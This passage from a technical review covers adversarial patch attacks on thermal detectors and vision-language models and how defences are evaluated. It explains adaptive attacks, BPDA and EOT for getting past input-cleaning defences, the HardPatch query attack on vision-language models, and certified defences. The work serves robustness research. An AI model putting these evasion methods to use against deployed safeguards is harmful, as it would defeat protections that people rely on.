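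HardPatch divides an image into squares and hides each in turn to find the one that most affects the model's answer. It replaces that square with noise, tries small random changes to the noise, and repeatedly adjusts it in the directions that push the answer further from the original or closer to a chosen false one. A separate text encoder measures how similar two answers are in meaning. If one square is not enough, HardPatch adds the next most influential one. Ai and colleagues report that the method is effective against several vision-language models.

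HardPatch is a much less practical threat than a universal patch someone could wear. It fits noise to one image and needs many queries with nearly identical versions of that image, which a service could limit or monitor. Finding a pattern that works across many people, distances and camera conditions would take far more queries. UCGP searched about 50 candidates in each of 100 rounds, even though it had more detailed feedback from features. Ai and colleagues' method also uses finely detailed noise, which would be hard to reproduce as heat.

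Answer-only access nevertheless makes it easier for an attacker to account for a defence in which the service cleans every image before passing it to the model. Each answer already reflects the cleaning, so an attacker who searches with these answers optimises against the model and its defence together, even without knowing that the defence exists.

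## Attacks designed against the defence

An attacker who searches using the protected model's outputs accounts for the defence automatically, but one who uses gradients has to include it in the gradient calculation deliberately. Most tests of thermal defences have skipped this step.

### The adaptive objective

Let P be the set of patches that an attacker could make, and gᵣ a cleaning step that makes random choices r. An adaptive attacker looks for the patch p in P that maximises

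L_g(p) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎,ₜ,ᵣ [ J( f( gᵣ( t( A(p, x) ) ) ), y ) ]

where A(p, x) is the patched image, t a random change of view, f the detector and J its loss. The average covers the defence's random choices as well as changes of view. A static attacker maximises the same expression without g and arrives at some patch p_static. That patch also belongs to P, so

max over p in P of L_g(p) ≥ L_g(p_static)

The best adaptive patch does at least as much damage as the static one, so a static test can overstate a defence's robustness but never understate it. The test doesn't show how large the error is. If an adaptive patch does less damage than a static one, the search missed better patches. DIFFender's adaptive results on photographs similarly suggest an inadequate search, because one classifier did slightly better under attack than without a patch.

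Against adversarial training, the attacker needs no g and simply optimises the patch on the retrained network. If the defence raises an alarm, the attacker also has to keep the alarm silent, and maximises

J( f( A(p, x) ), y ) − λ · D( A(p, x) )

where D is the patch detector's score and λ sets how much the alarm matters. Success then depends on whether P contains a patch that is both harmful and inconspicuous.

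### Computing gradients through a defence

Many defences contain steps that give an attacker's program no useful gradient, which can make a weak defence look strong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference whose designers claimed robustness against attackers with full access. Seven relied on this effect, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

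Bit squeezing illustrates the problem. It rounds grey values, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the output exactly as it was. The gradient is zero and the program has no direction to follow, although a slightly larger change might fool the model. Athalye and colleagues solved this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The program runs the real defence when it computes the model's output. When it computes the gradient, it replaces the awkward step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. A cleaning step should leave most of an image unchanged, so the simplest replacement is a function that does nothing:

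∇ₓ f( g(x) ) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

The program cleans the image, calculates how the model would respond to small changes in the cleaned version, and applies those changes to the original. Each update is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to average out over many updates. Using the replacement for the cleaning process to compute the output as well made the attack much weaker, and in one case useless.

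This do-nothing replacement is called a straight-through estimator. It also works for thresholds, such as the step in DIFFender that turns a map of differences into a mask of zeros and ones. That step still outputs the real mask, but the gradient passes through as if the threshold were absent.

Random defences need a different remedy. A gradient from one run fits only that run's random choices, so the attacker averages over several:

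∇ Eᵣ[ J( f( gᵣ(x) ), y ) ] = Eᵣ[ ∇ J( f( gᵣ(x) ), y ) ]

This method again uses expectation over transformation (EOT), but applies it to the defence's random choices instead of the camera's view. Ten runs per step were enough against one of the nine defences. Another defence resized and padded images at random. Its designers had called an attack over all the random choices computationally "impossible" and reported an accuracy of 32.8%, which EOT reduced to zero.

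Attacks using BPDA and EOT broke a group of defences that included bit squeezing, JPEG compression and total variation minimisation, three filters that recur in thermal studies. The best defences in the group had kept accuracy above 60%, but the attacks reduced accuracy under the strongest one to 0%, with changes no larger than the smallest in the original tests. The thermal studies that use these filters for comparison are therefore comparing new defences with weak baselines.

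The same work includes an attack on PixelDefend, a precedent for DIFFender that used an image generator to move suspicious images back towards natural ones. BPDA cut PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, which rests on a similar idea, held up better, with the attack succeeding only 45% of the time. Both results concern faint changes and older generators, so they don't predict how DIFFender would do, but they show that putting an image generator in front of a model doesn't guarantee protection.

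Attacking such a defence properly takes a lot of computing. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, DIFFender took about 12 seconds per image. Running it ten times at each of 1,000 optimisation steps would take about 33 hours per image, before any gradient calculation. Wei and colleagues gave their adaptive attacks 100 steps. Athalye and colleagues object to limits of this kind, such as "fewer than several thousand attack iterations", because slowing an attack down doesn't make a defence more robust.

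### Attacks without gradients, and signs of a weak test

Black-box search doesn't need gradients, so rounding and thresholds don't block it. However, it requires a large number of trials, which grows with the number of adjustable elements in the patch.

A patch optimised on a substitute, either another detector or a home-made copy of the defence, tends to be weaker than a direct attack, which makes it a useful test of the direct attack. Full access includes everything that a black-box attacker has, so if a transferred patch does better than one optimised with full access, something is wrong with the optimisation. Athalye and colleagues list several other symptoms:

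- A single large step does more damage than many small ones.
- Random sampling finds successful attacks where gradients find none.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.
- The success rate stays below 100% even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

DIFFender passes one of these checks because accuracy fell steadily as the patch grew beyond 5% of the image. The universal cold patch is mildly suspicious because its search did only a little better than random sampling.

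Athalye and colleagues recommend that researchers testing a defence settle every detail of it before designing the attack, and repeat the attack whenever the defence changes. They also recommend running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if it withstands all of them. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of 100 images, an attacker who can choose between them can fool it on all 100, but averaging the two results would give 50% robustness.

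Such advice has proved difficult to follow. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 further defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Each attack had to target the reason the defence was supposed to work, and no single method worked on all of them.

### The assumption behind each defence

Input purification depends on a patch differing from a natural image in a way the program can remove. In visible light, an attacker would have to give up texture to evade purification. A thermal patch has little texture anyway, which is why most simple filters failed even against static attacks.

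Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that broad shapes are generally harder to detect. They compared two visible-light attacks with 16 areas of ordinary photographs, using the wavelet measure behind their spectral defence. At the five finest scales, brightness varied much more strongly in both attacks than in the photographs. At the sixth, which compares areas within squares of 64 × 64 pixels, one attack varied about as much as the photographs. A large flat thermal shape varies mainly at such coarse scales, so it may also be harder to detect, but this is an inference because none of the thermal studies reports optimising a patch through a cleaning step.

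Adversarial training depends on having covered the attack, and some thermal studies have tested it with adaptive attacks. Hu and colleagues re-optimised both of their patches against retrained models, and Hu and Shi apparently did the same with their two-stage patch. In the original AIP study, adversarial training lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 93.6% to 64.6%, but Wei and colleagues do not specify whether they re-optimised the patches. Where patches were clearly re-optimised, the attacker still used the kind of pattern used in training. Of the adversarial training studies, *PBCAT* went beyond those patterns, but only in visible light.

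Patch detection assumes that a patch cannot hide a person without remaining recognisable as a patch. Nobody seems to have tested this on thermal images with an attack that targets both the person and patch detections. POD could be easier to evade than a separate patch detector. It is a YOLOv5 network, which multiplies each box's class score by an objectness score, so a pattern that lowered objectness in every nearby box would suppress "person" and "patch" together. But POD is trained to give patches high objectness, and perhaps no pattern that can be physically made would overcome that.

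Sensor fusion relies on the two cameras failing separately. This assumption failed when attackers tested it directly on thermal models. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* reports evasion of all four fusion designs. Consistency checks and SFPT's reliability weighting remain untested against adaptive attackers.

### How much protection survives

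Two thermal experiments report everything needed to compare a static test with an adaptive one. The share of the static protection that survives re-optimisation is

S = (ASR undefended − ASR adaptive) / (ASR undefended − ASR static)

For the universal cold patch (UPPA) against a retrained YOLOv3, the figures from Hu and colleagues give

S = (86.21 − 36.89) / (86.21 − 28.16) = 49.32 / 58.05 = 85%

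For the curved-grid patch (UCGP) against a retrained infrared vision-language model, the figures from Hu and colleagues give

S = (94.33 − 78.00) / (94.33 − 15.33) = 16.33 / 79.00 = 21%

Chance does not explain the gap. Assuming the tests are independent samples of the sizes the percentages imply, the ranges including the margin of error are about 64 to 106% for UPPA and 14 to 27% for UCGP.

These results still don't show that detectors are easier to protect than vision-language models, because almost everything else differed too. Hu and colleagues retrained the detector itself, but only small adapters for the vision-language models. The UPPA search tested about 550 patterns using only a confidence score for each, while the UCGP search tested about 5,000 and could use the encoder's features. A UPPA search nine times as long might have found a much better cold patch. The datasets and the definition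 of success also differed.

The ratio can also make a poor defence look good. If a defence lowers the ASR from 90% to 80%, and re-optimisation raises it to 81%, then 90% of the protection remains, but the attacker still succeeds about four times out of five. The ASR after adaptation, 36.89% for UPPA and 78.00% for UCGP, matters more to anyone who relies on the model.

A defence that keeps most of its benefit under adaptive attack in one study may not do so in another. In its original visible-light tests, SAC, the segmentation defence, kept 97% of its improvement in average precision (AP) under an adaptive attack. Zheng and colleagues repeated SAC's own adaptive attack in their benchmark and found the defence easy to bypass.

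### Zheng and colleagues' re-evaluation

That benchmark, presented at ICCV 2025, is the broadest comparison of patch defences for detectors. It covers 11 defences, two of which have formal guarantees. Zheng and colleagues used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to produce 94 universal patches, which they applied to photographs to make 94,000 images. The attacker had full access to each detector but, in the main tests, did not account for the defence.

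For the adaptive tests, Zheng and colleagues reused the attacks that the designers of SAC, Jedi, DIFFender, NutNet and Zmask had run on their own methods. (Zmask looks for unusually strong signals inside the detector.) They designed new attacks for the other four:

| Defence | What the adaptive attack added |
|---|---|
| Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | A penalty for patches that the defence recognises |
| Local gradients smoothing | A reward for smooth patches |
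| PAD | A requirement that the patch match its surroundings in content and image quality |

The attacks barely affected PAD but easily defeated SAC and local gradients smoothing. DIFFender resisted better than NutNet, which the paper attributes to DIFFender's randomness. Jedi and Zmask withstood the attacks because patches that avoided high entropy or strong internal signals did less harm.

Some of these explanations deserve more confidence than others. Zheng and colleagues suggest that PAD survived because gradients do not pass easily through Segment Anything, the large model it uses to find boundaries. Athalye and colleagues found false security in this same situation, and a black-box search or a smooth replacement for Segment Anything might do better than the attack on PAD did. Randomness is a similar case, since EOT was designed to deal with it. The DIFFender test is also weaker because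 the published code was incomplete and Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of the method. *PBCAT* gives another reason for caution, because none of the ten other defences in its adaptive tests kept a useful AP against adversarial clothing.

Jedi's result is better reasoned, since it implies that the attacker needs high entropy, which is what the defence measures. But it is the result least likely to carry over to thermal images, because AIP works without high entropy. Local gradients smoothing would probably do badly on them too, because its adaptive attacker had to make patches smooth, and thermal patches are already smooth.

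In the benchmark's physical tests, Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 kinds of printed patch at 3, 6 and 9 metres. PAD was among the best defences on digital images, but many others outperformed it in the physical tests because it tended to mistake people for patches. A defence could easily make the same mistake in a thermal image, where a person is often the most distinct shape in view.

Attackers may also want a detector to report a person who isn't there. Zheng and colleagues tested a patch designed to make YOLOv2 detect a person. On YOLOv3, adding Ad-YOLO raised the patch's AP as a false person from 23.36% to 25.84%, because Ad-YOLO itself misclassified the patch as a person. Adv-POD builds on Ad-YOLO, so it would be worth testing this kind of attack on thermal images.

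### Certified defences

Even a strong adaptive test may miss a better attack. A certified defence avoids this problem for a stated set of patches by proving that none of them can change the model's output. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this for image classifiers by covering parts of the image.

1. The defender chooses a set of masks such that any patch up to a stated size, wherever it is, lies completely under at least one of them.
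2. The program classifies the image once with each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
3. If they disagree, the program takes each masked image with a minority label and adds every possible second mask. If the label never changes, the program returns it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, the program returns the majority label.

Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Some mask m covers the whole patch. Under m, the patched and clean images are identical, so the label is correct whatever the second mask covers. If this correct label is in the minority, it passes step 3. A wrong minority label fails, because m is also one of the second masks and restores the correct label. If no label passes, the correct label must be the majority one. This holds for any patch pattern, so knowing the defence gives the attacker no advantage.

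The guarantee takes a lot of computation. For an image 224 pixels wide and a square patch 32 pixels wide (about 2% of the area), a defender using six mask positions in each direction needs 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide. Even an undisputed image takes 36 passes through the classifier, and checking the guarantee for one clean image takes 666. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly and could guarantee the answer for 62.1% against a patch of this size.

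Larger patches make the condition much harder to meet. The thermal patches in the DIFFender tests covered about 15% of the person. If a classifier received a square crop of the person, each mask for a patch that large would cover 24% of the crop, and a pair of masks could hide almost half of it. The classifier would have to recognise the person under every pair. A single-patch guarantee would not apply to adversarial clothing, or to HCB unless one mask could cover all its blocks together.

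Detectors need a different procedure because they return many boxes. ObjectSeeker, another certified method, blanks out everything on one side of a line, repeats this for many horizontal and vertical lines, and merges the boxes it finds. Zheng and colleagues compared it and DetectorGuard with the other defences on YOLOv3:

| Defence | AP with one patch (%) | AP with two patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
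| None | 32.20 | 29.83 |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 68.32 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 68.91 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 80.24 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 |

The certified methods did worse than PAD and NutNet, but the attack was static, and only the certified methods offer proven guarantees. These guarantees cover certain patches that hide objects, but not patches that change an object's label. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also rises steeply with the number of patches, and Zheng and colleagues give no results for either certified method with three patches.

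No certified defence for thermal or RGB-T detectors appears to exist. The closest multimodal method is probably MMCert (2024), which takes a vote over random subsets of each input and assumes a limit on how many elements the attacker can change. It was tested on road segmentation and emotion recognition. PatchCleanser's proof applies to any image classifier, so a defender could try the method on an infrared vision-language model that classifies images. For a paired visible and thermal input, the masks would have to cover the patch in both images and be wider wherever the cameras are misaligned.

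### Physical limits on the attacker

An adaptive attacker can use only patches that can be built and that a thermal camera can resolve. Huang and colleagues point out that materials come in discrete types, whereas most attacks on paired cameras optimise over continuous values. Rounding a patch to the grey levels that real materials can produce could undo the small adjustments that got it past a defence.

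Avoiding a defence may also mean reducing a patch's contrast, and studies disagree about how much this weakens the attack. Chen and colleagues concluded that size and contrast matter most to a thermal patch's strength, with an ASR of 82.44% for the darkest version of their patch and 60.39% for the brightest. Hu and colleagues found a smaller difference for UPPA, with 62.42% for the darkest version, 53.50% for a medium grey and 51.59% for the brightest. If that is typical, an attacker could give up much of the contrast and lose only about nine percentage points of ASR.

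Restricting a patch to simple patterns can make a successful one easier to find. When Hu and colleagues let their program choose every pixel of the UCGP patch freely, with the same number of trials, its attack success rate (ASR) against OpenAI CLIP dropped from 94.33% to 30.33%. The program had far more possible patterns to search but no efficient way to explore them. A defence makes the search harder still, so a failed black-box attack is weak evidence that no successful patch exists.

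A small set of buildable patterns also helps the defender, who can sometimes test all of them. At 1,000 images per second, a defender could try all of AdvDyn's patterns, about 17 million, on a single image with the device in a fixed position in under five hours. This test would be complete for that image and position and would need no gradients, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of positions, views and people grows.

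None of the thermal studies reports building a physical patch re-optimised against a defence. The adaptive results therefore come from digital patches, and a physical copy would probably be somewhat less effective. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated views leave out changes in air temperature, differences between materials and sensor distortions.

### The tests side by side

A defence that works well under attack can still be a poor choice if it damages ordinary images. *False Positives Matter* (2026) criticises earlier work on patch removal for overlooking areas wrongly marked as patches. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, DIFFender lowered the average AP on clean photographs from 92.70% to 86.55%, and the AP of one transformer detector from 92.23% to 76.31%.

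The table compares the main tests on infrared and multimodal models. Among the defences for infrared models, only adversarial training has clearly been tested against an adaptive attack, and only DIFFender has a reported physical test. A dash means the cost is unknown.

| Defence and model | Attack | Did the attacker adapt? | Setting | Cost on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five simple filters, thermal detectors (Wei and colleagues) | AIP, unified patch | No | Digital | 0 to 10.2% of people missed |
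| DIFFender, thermal detectors (Wei and colleagues) | AIP, unified patch | No | Digital and physical | 5.5 to 7.0% of people missed |
| Adversarial training, thermal detector (Wei and colleagues) | AIP | Not stated | Digital | – |
| Adversarial training, thermal detector (Hu and colleagues) | UPPA | Yes | Digital | – |
| KGAT with SALC, thermal detector (Zhao and colleagues) | AIP | Presumably | Digital | AP fell from 68.7 to 63.6% |
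| POD, thermal detector (Strack and colleagues) | AdvPatch, HCB, AIP | Not stated | Digital | None; AP rose from 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Adversarial training, visible and thermal detectors (Wei and colleagues) | Unified patch | Not stated | Digital | – |
| Adversarial training, visible and thermal detectors (Hu and Shi) | Two-stage patch | Apparently | Digital | – |
| Eight defences, RGB-T detectors | RGB-T clothing | Not stated | Not stated | – |
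| Watermarking, infrared vision-language model (Hu and colleagues) | UCGP | No | Digital | – |
| Adversarial training, infrared vision-language model (Hu and colleagues) | UCGP | Yes | Digital | – |
| NutVLM, visible-light driving model (Peng and colleagues) | Patches on traffic signs | No | Digital | None; score rose from 55.57 to 56.07 |
| DiffCAP, visible-light vision-language models (Fu and colleagues) | Faint noise | Yes | Digital | 8.8 points on questions about text |
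| F3, visible-light vision-language models (Zhang, Xie and colleagues) | Faint noise | Yes | Digital | 12.7 points on one model |
| Feature suppression, robot models (Horiba and colleagues) | Colour patch | No | Simulated | None on π0.5; 4.8 points on SmolVLA |
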